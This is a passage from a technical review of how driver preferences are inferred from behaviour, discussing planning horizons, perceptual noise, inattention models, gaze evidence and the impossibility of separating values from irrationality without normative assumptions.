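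Many driving models instead use a sharp horizon, where the driver weighs everything within it fully and ignores the rest. A driver with a four-second horizon brakes 27% of the time when a danger is five seconds ahead, whether the weight on the danger is 2 or 2,000. An analyst who assumes a longer horizon will conclude that this driver does not mind the danger. The models Rawat and Rust concentrate on have no cut-off, because people in them maximise discounted rewards over an infinite future.

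### Estimating the horizon together with the weights

Ozkan and Ma (2022), in *Inverse Resource Rational Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Model*, tried to estimate both a driver's weights and how far ahead the driver plans. Resource rationality is the idea that people make the best use of limited mental resources. Their data came from one person following another car in a driving simulator through nine scenarios, 30 times each. They used 25 runs of each scenario for fitting and five for testing.

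Ozkan and Ma cut the driving into 12-second segments and fitted each segment three times, assuming that the driver planned two, three or four seconds ahead. The features included acceleration, deviation from the speed limit and the gap to the car in front. For each segment, they kept the horizon that gave the smallest difference between observed and expected features. The distribution of these best-fitting horizons varied between scenarios. They conclude that the driver's cognitive resources change over time.

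The evidence for this is weak. In the training segment they show, all three horizons come close to the driver's actual speed once the weights have adjusted, as one would expect if changes in the weights can compensate for changes in the horizon. The rule for choosing the best horizon is also doubtful. A successful maximum-entropy fit makes the observed and expected features agree whatever the horizon, so the remaining difference may mostly reflect how well the fitting procedure converged. The comparison may also favour short horizons, because the model starts each planning period from the driver's actual position, speed and acceleration, and a two-second trajectory has little time to diverge from the driver's.

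For the test runs, Ozkan and Ma drew horizons and weights at random from the fitted distributions and used them to simulate a driver. The root-mean-square errors were 1.28 m/s in speed and 0.51 m/s² in acceleration. Ozkan and Ma give no errors for a fixed-horizon model, so it is unclear whether estimating the horizon improved the predictions. They also did not test the method on simulated drivers with known horizons and weights, which would have shown whether it can recover those values.

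### How noise and delay flatten choices

Suppose a driver wants a gap of at least three seconds before pulling out, but misjudges gaps by a random amount with standard deviation $s$. If the true gap is $x$, the driver pulls out with probability $\Phi((x-3)/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Without noise, this probability would jump from 0 to 1 at three seconds. Noise turns the jump into a slope, which at three seconds has a steepness of $1/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$. In a maximum-entropy model with a weight of $b$ on the gap, the steepness there is $b/4$. Setting the two equal gives

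$$b = \frac{4}{s\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx \frac{1.6}{s}$$

A driver who misjudges gaps by half a second gets a weight of 3.2, and one who misjudges them by a full second gets 1.6. The second driver seems to care half as much about the gap, although both want it to be exactly three seconds.

If drivers assume that what they see is accurate, this noise makes their comparison of two options less reliable, which lowers all the inferred weights by about the same factor and leaves the trade-offs intact. But drivers who know that their view is poor will rely partly on experience. If experience and the present view are equally reliable, the best estimate of the risk lies halfway between them, so the driver responds to only half of any difference in the actual risk. The driver can read their own speed from the speedometer, so it needs no correction. A driver with weights of 8 on speed and 6 on risk will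 then behave as if the weights were in the ratio 8 to 3. Even though this driver is making the best possible use of the information, they appear willing to take twice as much risk for the same gain in speed as they really are. Since distant objects are harder to judge, drivers may also respond less to distant risks, which can look like discounting.

Drivers also miss slow changes altogether. They judge how fast they are approaching a vehicle partly by looming, the rate at which its image grows in their eyes. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) assume that drivers cannot detect looming below 0.00215 radians per second. Looming is about $Wv/D^2$ for a vehicle of width $W$ at distance $D$, where $v$ is the closing speed. If a car travelling at 110 km/h approaches a 2.5-metre-wide lorry travelling at 85 km/h,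 looming reaches the threshold at about 90 metres. An analyst who assumes perfect perception would interpret the driver's lack of response at 100 metres as indifference.

Delay has a similar effect. Suppose a driver closing in on a slower car at 10 m/s decides to brake at a distance of 40 metres, but takes a second to react. By then the gap is 30 metres, and avoiding a collision requires a deceleration of 1.7 m/s² instead of 1.25. An analyst who assumes that decisions take effect at once will infer that the driver was content with a shorter gap and harder braking. In traffic where gaps vary a lot, delay also makes drivers seem less sensitive to the gap, because the analyst compares each action with the gap at that moment, while the driver was responding to the gap a second earlier.

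The timing of a response can help to separate poor perception from weak concern. Imagine that a simulator suddenly shortens the gap by one metre and holds it there for a moment. With each look, the driver's estimate moves a fraction $k$ of the remaining way towards the truth, and the driver brakes with a strength of $B$ times the estimated change. After $n$ looks, the braking is

$$B\left[1 - (1-k)^n\right]$$

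With $k = 0.5$ and $B = 0.4$, the first three responses are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.35. With $k = 0.25$ and $B = 0.8$, they are 0.20, 0.35 and 0.46. The first response is the same in both cases because it depends only on the product of $k$ and $B$. The later responses differ, so we can use them to tell a driver who sees well and cares little from one who sees poorly and cares more.

This separation is cleanest when the car's motion is linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is normally distributed. Then $k$ does not depend on the costs and $B$ does not depend on the perceptual noise, which is a standard result in control theory. The separation also requires the driver to know how noisy their own perception is. Drivers who overrate their eyesight will use too large a $k$, and the analyst will then underestimate the noise. Sensible drivers leave a longer gap in fog because they see poorly. Noise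 and costs then jointly determine what they do, and separating the two requires a fuller model.

### Driver models with explicit limits

Several recent models include such limits from the start. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models people taking back control from an automated car. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala, 2025) models people who use a touchscreen while driving. Schumann and colleagues model drivers who suddenly have to avoid a collision. All three fix some of the preferences or limits in advance.

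| Model | Fitted or tuned | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Perceptual noise at near and far range, reaction delay, weight on looming | All other rewards, such as −8 for a crash and +100 for arriving |
| Jokinen and colleagues | Noise in steering, in seeing the car's position and in the sense of time; weight on driving relative to the touchscreen task | Penalties for leaving the road and for driving too fast or too slowly |
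| Schumann and colleagues | Preferences about speed, braking, steering, lanes and collisions; noise in predicting the other car; number of plans considered; how fast evidence builds up | Looming threshold, six-second planning horizon |

In the takeover study, 41 drivers in a simulator each took control 32 times as their car approached roadworks at 100 km/h. Before most takeovers they had been reading, watching a video or playing a phone game. The model keeps updating its four fitted parameters from the last half-second of driving. Sun and colleagues tested it on 200 takeovers that ended in a collision. It predicted 80.5% of the collisions at least a second ahead, while a version without cognitive limits predicted 12.0%. Because every one of these takeovers ended in a collision, the test could not reveal false alarms, and a model that always predicted a collision would have scored 100%.

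The effects of the fitted parameters are also hard to tell apart. A driver who does not brake for the roadworks may see them poorly, react slowly or put little weight on looming. Half a second of driving is little evidence for choosing between these explanations, especially as the model allows delays of up to two seconds. Sun and colleagues therefore sensibly looked for independent evidence in eye movements. On average, more than 75% of the periods with unusually high estimated noise overlapped with unusual eye movements. But any overlap counted as a match, and 35% of all moments were unusual by one criterion alone. Many matches would therefore occur by chance, and Sun and colleagues do not estimate how many.

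In the touchscreen model, drivers become less certain of the car's position the longer they look away, until looking back at the road is worth more than continuing the task. Jokinen and colleagues tuned the model to a simulator experiment and then, without retuning it, predicted glances in 27,676 sequences of touchscreen interactions recorded in more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars. It correctly predicted shorter glances at higher speeds and longer ones with lane-centring assistance. Across three speed ranges, with and without assistance, the $R^2$ was 0.97. The root-mean-square error was 1.7, compared with 0.11 for glances in the simulator, so the model predicted how glances changed with speed and assistance much better than how long they lasted.

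The tuned weight of 5 on driving depends on the noise parameters. More noise and a larger weight on driving both make drivers look back at the road sooner, so a noisier model with a smaller weight might predict similar glances. Jokinen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously test how flexible the noise parameters are.

Schumann and colleagues use active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to bring about the observations they expect and prefer. The preferences are probability distributions, and their logarithms work like a reward. For example, the model's preference over speed $v$ is a normal distribution centred on $v_0$ with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, which contributes $-(v-v_0)^2/(2 \times 0.5^2) = -2(v-v_0)^2$ to the reward. A narrower distribution would give speed a larger weight. Simulated drivers keep to their current plan until enough evidence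 builds up that it is going badly, and then choose from a limited number of new plans.

This model is the clearest example of how limits on planning and perception can be mistaken for preferences. When an oncoming car drifted into the driver's lane at a medium angle, the simulated driver crashed in 82.3% of runs. Letting it consider ten times as many plans reduced this to 51.6%, and removing its uncertainty about the other car's movements prevented every crash. Neither change altered its preferences. Most of the human drivers in the same situation also crashed. An analyst who assumed unlimited planning and accurate predictions would have to attribute those crashes to drivers placing little weight on avoiding collisions.

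Schumann and colleagues tuned the model to two kinds of emergency and then tested it on a third, in which a car turning right fails to give way. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of human drivers'. This is good evidence for the model as a whole, but weaker evidence for its individual parameters. They tuned 13 of these by hand, usually trying only three or four values for each, and then checked the results mostly by changing one parameter at a time, which cannot reveal parameters that compensate for each other.

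The strength of a driver's preferences and the speed at which evidence builds up can compensate for each other. Evidence against the current plan grows by $\lambda$ times the gap between the plan's reward and the best possible reward, so doubling all the preferences and halving $\lambda$ leaves reaction times unchanged. The ranking of plans also stays the same, apart from the effect of the value assigned to gathering information, which made little difference in these emergencies. A quick reaction may therefore mean that the driver has strong preferences or that evidence builds up quickly.

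### Drivers who follow rules of thumb

All these models assume that drivers try to find the best action. *Calibration of Human Driving Behavior and Preference Using Naturalistic Traffic Data* (2021) argues that no driver can solve such complex problems in real time, and that people mostly rely on rules of thumb.

A driver can always stay two seconds behind the car in front without weighing safety against speed. An analyst can still describe this driver with a reward function, such as one that falls with the square of the deviation from two seconds. Since some reward function fits any behaviour, a good fit does not show that the driver optimised anything, but the function can usefully summarise what the driver does.

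The 2021 study uses data from an experiment in which 22 people drove round a 230-metre circle and stop-and-go waves formed without any obstacle. In its model, drivers choose an acceleration by looking a short way ahead and assuming that the others will keep their speed. The researchers fitted a reward function to each driver separately, and similar waves appeared when they simulated all the drivers together. The reward functions therefore described more than the individual trajectories, although the researchers had chosen their form partly because it reproduced the waves.

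The study also shows how little of the reward function the data determine. A change in how far drivers look ahead can substitute for a change in the form of the reward, and a large collision penalty with a small safety margin has much the same effect as a smaller penalty with a larger margin. The data could reliably determine only four parameters. The researchers chose to estimate the desired speed, the safety margin, the unsteadiness of the driver's acceleration and the measurement error, and fixed the rest by hand.

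The method recovered all four parameters from simulated drivers with known values, but these drivers accelerated much more steadily than the real ones. Some real drivers' estimates were implausible until the researchers pulled the desired speeds and safety margins towards common values. Without this adjustment, a few drivers would have had desired speeds too high for traffic waves to form, or safety margins so small that they crashed in the simulation. The adjustment hardly changed how well the model fitted each driver.

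A reward function may describe what a driver values or only summarise how they drive, and the difference matters most when conditions change. A driver who weighs risk against time will leave a longer gap on an icy road, while one who follows the two-second rule will not. Recordings from dry roads might not distinguish the two.

The 2021 study's reward functions also reproduced how traffic changed with density on a larger circle, which gives some support for using them elsewhere. To simulate a motorway, however, the researchers had to multiply the desired speeds and safety margins by about three. A higher desired speed is reasonable on a faster road, but a reward function that captured why drivers keep their distance should have produced the longer gaps by itself.

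A simulator could test this more directly by reducing the tyres' grip without warning and letting drivers feel the difference the first time they brake. Drivers who lengthened their following distance straight away would probably be taking the consequences into account, while those who did so only after several near misses would more likely be replacing one rule with another. Drivers with experience of winter roads would be harder to classify, because they may already have a rule for ice.

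## Inattention in recorded traffic scenes

A driver may cross a patch of ice because avoiding it didn't seem worth the trouble or because they never noticed it. Noisy perception makes what a driver sees less accurate, but inattention can leave an object out of the driver's plans altogether. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, take the driver's reward function as known and estimate what the driver tends to overlook, whereas the usual approach is to infer the reward function from behaviour.

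### Planning with part of the scene

Their model builds on value-guided construal, a theory of how people simplify a problem before planning. A construal is the set of objects a person takes into account, out of all those present. For example, a driver might be overtaking one car on a motorway while another is in the overtaking lane and a third is parked at the roadside. Ignoring the car in the overtaking lane could cause a crash, but the driver can ignore the parked car to save effort without affecting the outcome. According to the theory, the driver will therefore consider the first two cars when planning and ignore the third.

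*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) proposed the theory and tested it with mazes. In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes with seven obstacles each, then rated how aware they were of each obstacle. They gave higher ratings to the obstacles that, according to the theory, they would include in their mental representations. The theory also predicted which obstacles people remembered and, when the obstacles were hidden, which ones they uncovered with the mouse. It still helped to predict memory after the researchers accounted for how well other people remembered the obstacles after seeing the same patterns or following the same routes without planning. This is good evidence about planning in a static maze, but traffic moves and drivers have less time to think.

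In the version for drivers, planning works as follows:

1. For each subset $C$ of the objects in the scene, find the policy $\pi_C$ that would be best if nothing else were there.
2. Work out how much reward that policy would earn in the real scene, with every object present. Subtract one point of mental effort for each object in the subset. This gives the value of the subset:
$$\text{VOR}(s,C) = V(s,\pi_C) - |C|$$
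3. Add the driver's personal bias, $H_\lambda(s,C) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, n_i(C)$, where $n_i(C)$ is the number of objects of type $i$ in the subset. A negative $\lambda_{\text{ice}}$ means that the driver tends to ignore ice.
4. Choose a subset with probability proportional to $e^{\text{VOR}(s,C) + H_\lambda(s,C)}$ and follow its policy until the end of the episode.

Suppose a traffic cone is in the way, and a driver loses 10 points for hitting it and 2 for going round it. Noticing the cone saves 8 points but takes 1 point of effort, so the log-odds of noticing it are 7, and an unbiased driver almost always does. A bias of −7 lowers the log-odds to 0, so the driver notices the cone half the time.

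An analyst sees the actions but not the subset behind them, and so has to add up the probability of the trajectory $\zeta$ over every subset the driver might have used:

$$P(\zeta \mid \lambda) = \sum_C \pi_\lambda(C \mid s_1) \prod_t \pi_C(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_\lambda(C \mid s_1)$ is the probability of choosing subset $C$ at the start. The best estimate of the biases is the one that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. A detour around a cone is likely only under subsets that contain the cone, so it is evidence against a strong bias to ignore cones.

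The formulas also show that behaviour cannot separate bias from mental effort. Each object of type $i$ adds $\lambda_i - 1$ to the score of a subset. If the effort were 6 points per object and every bias were 5 points higher, the driver would behave the same. The estimated biases therefore depend on the assumption that noticing an object takes one point of effort, but the differences between a driver's biases do not.

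### Which biases a grid world reveals

Banerjee and colleagues first tested the method on a small grid with parked cars, cones and patches of ice. The driver earns 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip, and loses 10 for hitting a cone. Ice has no penalty of its own, but a car on it slips sideways with a probability of 0.4 and may hit something. In the paper's example, a driver with a bias of −10 on ice crosses the first of two patches and avoids the second, which is more dangerous, while a driver with a bias of −100 crosses both.

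The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers, each with a random bias between −50 and 50 for each type of object. Each driver made five trips in each of 25 scenarios. From each driver's 125 trips, the method recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but those about parked cars less accurately.

This is because a bias shows in behaviour only if it changes what the driver notices. A driver who overlooks a parked car directly ahead loses 100 points for the crash and forfeits 100 for the goal, so noticing the car is worth about 200 points. Even with a bias of −50, the log-odds of noticing are about 149. All the simulated drivers would practically always see such a car and steer round it, whatever their bias. For the cone in the earlier example, the same range of biases moves the log-odds from −43 to 57, which makes an obvious difference to how the simulated drivers behave. A parked car can still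 provide evidence about the bias when the risk of a collision is small, for instance because the car stands beside a patch of ice.

This is a serious limitation for safety research, which is most interested in the dangerous objects that drivers overlook. A driver with a bias of −190 would overlook about one in 8,000 parked cars directly ahead, so a sample of 125 trips would almost never include a case. The model also assumes that people are least likely to overlook whatever would hurt them most. If real drivers miss a motorcyclist as easily as a traffic cone, the model can represent this only with a very large negative bias against noticing motorcyclists.

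### Extra rewards for ice

Standard inverse optimal control would have to explain the same behaviour with a different reward function. To test how well it could do this, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 100 trips by a driver with a bias of −10 on ice. They gave the standard method the true rewards for cones, parked cars and the goal, then used it to fit extra rewards for driving on ice and for driving on ice between cones, along with the discount factor and two kinds of choice noise.

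The best fit was still poor. The original driver crossed two patches of ice between the cones about equally often, but the fitted driver crossed the first and largely avoided the second. It also drove more erratically and sometimes missed the goal. A likely explanation is that a driver who overlooks ice crosses it when it lies on the quickest route and expects to go straight, while a driver who likes ice knows about the risk of slipping and needs a reward large enough to outweigh it.

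The fit was poor partly because the researchers allowed so few extra rewards. A separate reward for every action in every state can reproduce any policy, for example by setting each reward to the log-probability that the driver chooses that action. But such a reward could still miss that inattention persists through a trip. Suppose a driver encounters two patches of ice on every trip. On half of their trips they overlook the ice and cross both patches, and on the other half they notice it and cross neither. A model in which each choice depends only on the car's present position could match the 50% crossing rate at each patch, but would predict that the driver crosses exactly one patch on half of all trips. The mismatch would show that the model is wrong, but not that inattention is the cause, because a driver who is in a hurry on half of their trips could produce the same pattern.

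In simpler situations, the wrong model can fit perfectly. Suppose a short cut over ice is worth 1 unit of reward more than the way round, but the risk of slipping carries a penalty of 3. With the choice noise set to one, a driver takes the short cut 12% of the time after noticing the ice and 73% otherwise. If the driver overlooks the ice on half of their trips, they take the short cut 43% of the time overall. An analyst who assumes full attention can match this rate exactly by setting the penalty to 1.3, less than half its true value.

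A second short cut with the same benefit and twice the risk would expose the mistake, because the analyst would expect the driver to take it 17% of the time, but the driver would take it 37% of the time. However, if the analyst also estimates the benefit of the short cut, the model again fits both percentages exactly, now with an estimated penalty for slipping of 0.24. Poor fit can reveal a misspecification only when the recordings contain more variation than the model's free parameters can account for.

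The estimates may not look uncertain. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) simulated people walking through three mazes to one of two goals. Some did not realise that they could pass through openings in the walls, so they could reach their preferred goal in only one maze and went to the second-best goal in the other two. A model that inferred only preferences estimated with high confidence that these people preferred the second-best goal.

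A model that inferred both preferences and knowledge of the openings identified the true preference. Of 100 people who watched the same routes, 70% did too, compared with at least 98% in three easier cases. Rane and colleagues compare the situation to that of a driver who starts to change lanes without seeing a car in the blind spot. An automatic braking system should not treat the lane change as a sign that the driver wants to hit the other car. The researchers' joint model had an easy task, though, because it only had to infer whether a person knew about the openings and which of two goals they preferred.

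### Ten recorded scenes with simulated drivers

For a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues chose ten scenes from Waymo Open Motion in which a car had to perform a manoeuvre such as giving way, merging or changing lanes. A neural network already trained to drive in a simulator controlled this car, while all the other vehicles followed their recorded tracks. The researchers imitated inattention by removing vehicles from the network's input. In one motorway scene, the network went round a slower vehicle when that was the only one in its input. When the input included only a vehicle behind, the network drove straight towards its goal and crashed.

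Each simulated driver paid attention to exactly one vehicle per trip. This kept the calculation manageable, since a scene with 15 vehicles has 15 one-vehicle subsets but 32,768 subsets in total. Even so, the researchers had to simulate 166 subsets 40 times each to estimate their values. The restriction also means the test provides no evidence about mental effort, because every subset contains one vehicle and is assigned the same effort.

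The three biases concerned a vehicle's position relative to the driver's direction of travel, the angle between the two vehicles' headings, and whether the vehicle was approaching. The researchers simulated 215 drivers with different biases and recorded 80 nine-second trajectories for each. The method recovered the biases reliably. In a separate test using 1.5 to 75 minutes of driving, the estimates improved little after about 12 minutes, the combined length of one driver's 80 trajectories.

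The simulated drivers faced each of the ten scenes eight times, choosing anew what to notice each time, whereas a human driver encounters a given scene once. Twelve minutes of driving would be a modest amount to collect from one person, but the Waymo recordings are far too short to provide it, at 20 seconds each.

More importantly, the analyst used the same model to generate the behaviour and to interpret it, and knew the reward function, the possible biases and the network that did the driving. The results show that these biases are identifiable if drivers work as the model assumes, which is useful to know before collecting data. They are not evidence that human drivers work this way.

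### Inattention or indifference

Knowing the reward function does much of the work in these tests. Consider again the driver who would lose 10 points by hitting a cone and has a bias of −7, and compare them with one who would lose only 6 points and has a bias of −3. If going round costs $d$ points, less than either penalty, the log-odds of noticing the cone are

$$10 - d - 1 - 7 = 6 - d - 1 - 3 = 2 - d$$

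Both drivers notice the cone equally often. If they always take the best action given what they have noticed, both go round it whenever they see it. Only the sum of the penalty and the bias affects their behaviour, so the analyst cannot tell which driver minds cones more and which is more attentive to them. If the detour lost them 8 points, the first driver would go round after noticing the cone and the second would not, but the first would notice it on only about one trip in 400.

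Highlighting the cone on a windscreen display could distinguish the two drivers. When the detour carries an 8-point penalty, the first driver would start going round the cone, while the second would still drive over it. Real drivers might also take the highlighting as advice, so a control group should see harmless objects highlighted too.

Another limitation is that the simulated drivers keep the same subset for the whole trip. A real driver may check a mirror and notice a new car several times in nine seconds. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people build up their picture of a scene while planning. They imagine moving along a route, look a little way ahead, and consider an obstacle only when the imagined route is about to meet it.

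This also avoids a difficulty with value-guided construal. Finding the exact value of a subset requires working out what would happen in the complete scene, and a person who could do that would not need to simplify. When Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze experiments, their model's predictions of which obstacles people uncovered with the mouse correlated with the data at 0.88 and 0.95 in two experiments, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. For memory, the difference was small (0.95 against 0.93).

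The two theories can explain the same oversight differently. Under Chen and colleagues' model, someone who never thinks of overtaking has no reason to consider the cars in the overtaking lane, even if overtaking would have been the better choice. An analyst using value-guided construal might instead attribute the oversight to a bias against noticing cars in that lane.

### Gaze as additional evidence

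Recordings of where drivers look could help separate what they noticed from what they wanted. In the short-cut example, suppose the driver notices the ice whenever they look at it and never otherwise. The analyst can then compare trips on which the driver looked at the ice with trips on which they didn't. The driver takes the short cut on 12% of the first group and 73% of the second, or log-odds of −2 and 1. The difference of 3 is the true weight the driver gives to avoiding a slip.

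However, people can look at something without noticing it. If the driver fails to notice the ice on a fifth of the trips on which they look at it, they will take the short cut on 24% of all the trips on which they look, and the same calculation will put the cost of slipping at 2.1. People can also pay attention to things without looking at them. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, Shea and Fleming (2025) asked participants to keep their eyes on the centre of a maze and monitored their eye movements. Participants were still more aware of some obstacles than others, and tended to notice irrelevant obstacles when these were close to relevant ones. This effect was considerably stronger in some people than in others.

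Estimating what a driver is aware of therefore requires more than gaze direction. Zhu, Misu and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism*, improved such predictions in a driving simulator by adding object properties, peripheral vision and memory. *MAAD* (2021) estimates a driver's awareness of a scene from imprecise gaze measurements.

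There appears to be no published test of attention-aware inverse planning on human drivers as of late 2026, with or without gaze data. The closest studies use gaze for other purposes. Biswas, Gideon and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance*, wanted collision warnings to depend on what the driver had seen. They assume that drivers who look away expect the car ahead to keep the speed at which they last saw it. If that car braked at 3 m/s² during a two-second glance away, the driver would think it was 6 metres further ahead than it was. This assumption is probably more realistic than removing the car from the driver's plan.

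Biswas and colleagues selected 60 warning episodes from more than 2,200 hours of ordinary driving by 37 people, and had observers judge where the drivers were looking and whether they needed a warning. Their results cover 46 episodes. Adding gaze to a conventional warning system raised the number of necessary warnings it gave from 6 to 11 out of 15, but also raised false alarms from 5 to 9 out of 31. The numbers are small, and the study does not estimate drivers' preferences or lasting biases.

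*Active Sensing Shapes Real-World Decision-Making through Dynamic Evidence Accumulation* (Lu, Liu and Yang, 2026) models lane changes and car following in about 370 minutes of real driving with recorded eye movements. In the model, evidence for or against a lane change builds up over time, with more weight given to the vehicle the driver is looking at. The predicted probabilities of changing lanes had a mean squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.024 for an established model. That model also uses gaze, so the comparison does not show how much gaze contributes.

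Larger gaze datasets exist, but not all are suitable for this purpose. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists one with more than 1,200 videos and another with 2,000 accident videos. Biswas and colleagues point out that existing gaze data mostly come from uneventful driving or from people watching videos in a laboratory. Laboratory viewers cannot brake or steer, so their gaze cannot be matched with driving decisions of their own.

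Better data may become easier to collect. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) describes a system that uses images of the driver's face and the road ahead to identify which object the driver is looking at. Knowing the object is more useful here than knowing the general direction of gaze, because a construal is a list of objects.

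## Whether values can be separated from irrationality

Banerjee and colleagues could estimate what drivers overlook because they already knew the reward function. Most other driving studies assume a model of how people choose, then estimate the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an analyst who knows neither the reward function nor how people choose cannot separate the two from behaviour alone. They also argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help.

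### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$. The planner maps any reward function to a policy, so it contains everything about how the person turns wants into actions, including foresight, false beliefs and inattention. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

A driver who follows lorries at a gap of one second on the motorway and brakes for pedestrians in town may know the risk of a short gap and accept it, or may dislike risk but underestimate it. Three much stranger combinations of values and rationality also fit the same driving.

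| Planner | Reward function | A car that maximised this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Would drive exactly like the driver |
| Indifferent: drives this way whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Could drive in any way at all |
| Perverse: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | Would never do what the driver does |

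Under the first pair, the driver never makes a mistake. Under the second, no action can be a mistake because nothing matters to the driver. Under the third, every action is a mistake. The third reward function sensibly favours dropping back from the lorry on the motorway, but it also favours not braking for pedestrians in town.

These pairs are special cases of a general result. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner can ignore its input and always return that policy. Driving data alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

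Potential shaping leaves the driver's reward ambiguous even when the analyst knows the planner, but observing the same driver on dry and wet roads can reduce that ambiguity. Observing more environments does not help separate values from irrationality, because the indifferent planner can return whatever the driver did in each one. Paying drivers to leave a longer gap would not refute this planner either, since the policy it returns can include leaving a longer gap when paid.

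Armstrong and Mindermann also consider a machine that has to act when the reward function is unknown. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever the machine does, its loss is at least half the largest possible under some reward function. Suppose a car must choose between a short gap and a long one, and one is worth 1 and the other −1. Choosing wrongly loses 2 units. Tossing a coin loses 1 unit on average, whichever gap is better, and no other method has a smaller worst-case loss.

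### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often face many theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. The argument has four steps:

1. Take the simplest planner and reward function that fit the driving, and suppose that the program for this pair is a million bits long.
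2. A short extra instruction, "apply this planner to this reward function", turns it into a program for the driver's policy.
3. Another short instruction turns the policy into one of the three strange pairs. For the indifferent planner, it is "return this policy and ignore the reward".
4. If the extra instructions take at most 100 bits, each strange pair needs at most 1,000,100 bits. All three are therefore among the simplest explanations.

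A reward function often summarises driving far more briefly than a list of actions for every situation, but this doesn't rule out the strange pairs, because they can use the same summary. For example, the indifferent planner's program could be "whatever the reward, do what a short-sighted driver with weights of 8 on speed and 6 on risk would do". This program predicts the driving just as briefly, but its weights don't represent what the driver wants.

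Choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour also does not distinguish a reward function from its negative. If the sign of every reward is reversed and the planner minimises reward instead of maximising it, the behaviour stays the same. A program that minimises reward is about as long as one that maximises it, so the explanation that a driver competently avoids crashes is about as simple as the explanation that the driver incompetently seeks them.

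### What the argument assumes and leaves unproved

The result depends on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a reasonable language, in which the extra instructions are short. They also assume that the analyst knows the policy and the environment perfectly, which makes the result stronger, since real analysts know less.

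The four steps do not prove that the strange pairs are simpler than the true one. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit, so a difference of 20 bits makes the simpler explanation about a million times as probable. If the true pair were the simplest, the prior might still favour it strongly over the three strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the claim that the true pair contains much more information than the behaviour does. They offer this as a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments.

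A full account of someone's biases has to specify how large each one is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. Working out what people want would require knowing how much of each price was a mistake. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people gave conflicting answers about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, sometimes changing their minds after hearing an argument. If the correct division between values and mistakes depends on such judgements, behaviour alone does not determine it.

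This makes the conjecture plausible for human values as a whole. It is less clear that it holds for a narrow task such as keeping a distance, where a few weights and one misjudged probability might adequately explain the behaviour. Even there, the reversed version of that explanation would be about as simple.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because one of the two is already trivial in each strange pair. Requiring both to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but an analyst could still meet this requirement by using the indifferent planner in some situations and the perfect planner in others.

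### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that analysts need normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and which behaviour is roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. People constantly make them about each other and often agree, which suggests that they share some. Most people would probably agree that a driver who moves into a lane without seeing the car in the blind spot has made a mistake, but they would probably agree much less about how short a gap is reasonable.

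An analyst could assume that a tailgater who brakes in alarm and then keeps a longer gap for several minutes had misjudged the earlier gap. The alarm would then be evidence of a mistaken belief about risk. Someone else could argue from the same trajectory that the alarm distorted the driver's judgement and that the earlier gap was what the driver really wanted.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can help separate their values from their irrationality. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who stays in a hand of poker against Bob. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he looks confident. She makes the same choice either way, but reaches it by different steps. A record of those steps would distinguish the two motives only if the analyst knew what each step meant, which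 is hard to establish for a human brain.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) presents a general method in which the researcher imposes some factors as a standard and learns others from the data. The imposed factors determine how the researcher interprets the learned ones.

### Learning biases from known rewards

If researchers know what people want in some tasks, they can learn how people go wrong in those tasks and use this to interpret people's behaviour in others. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this idea on simulated agents moving through small grids. The agents included optimal ones and others that were short-sighted, gave too much weight to immediate rewards, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each kind also had a version whose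 choices were partly random.

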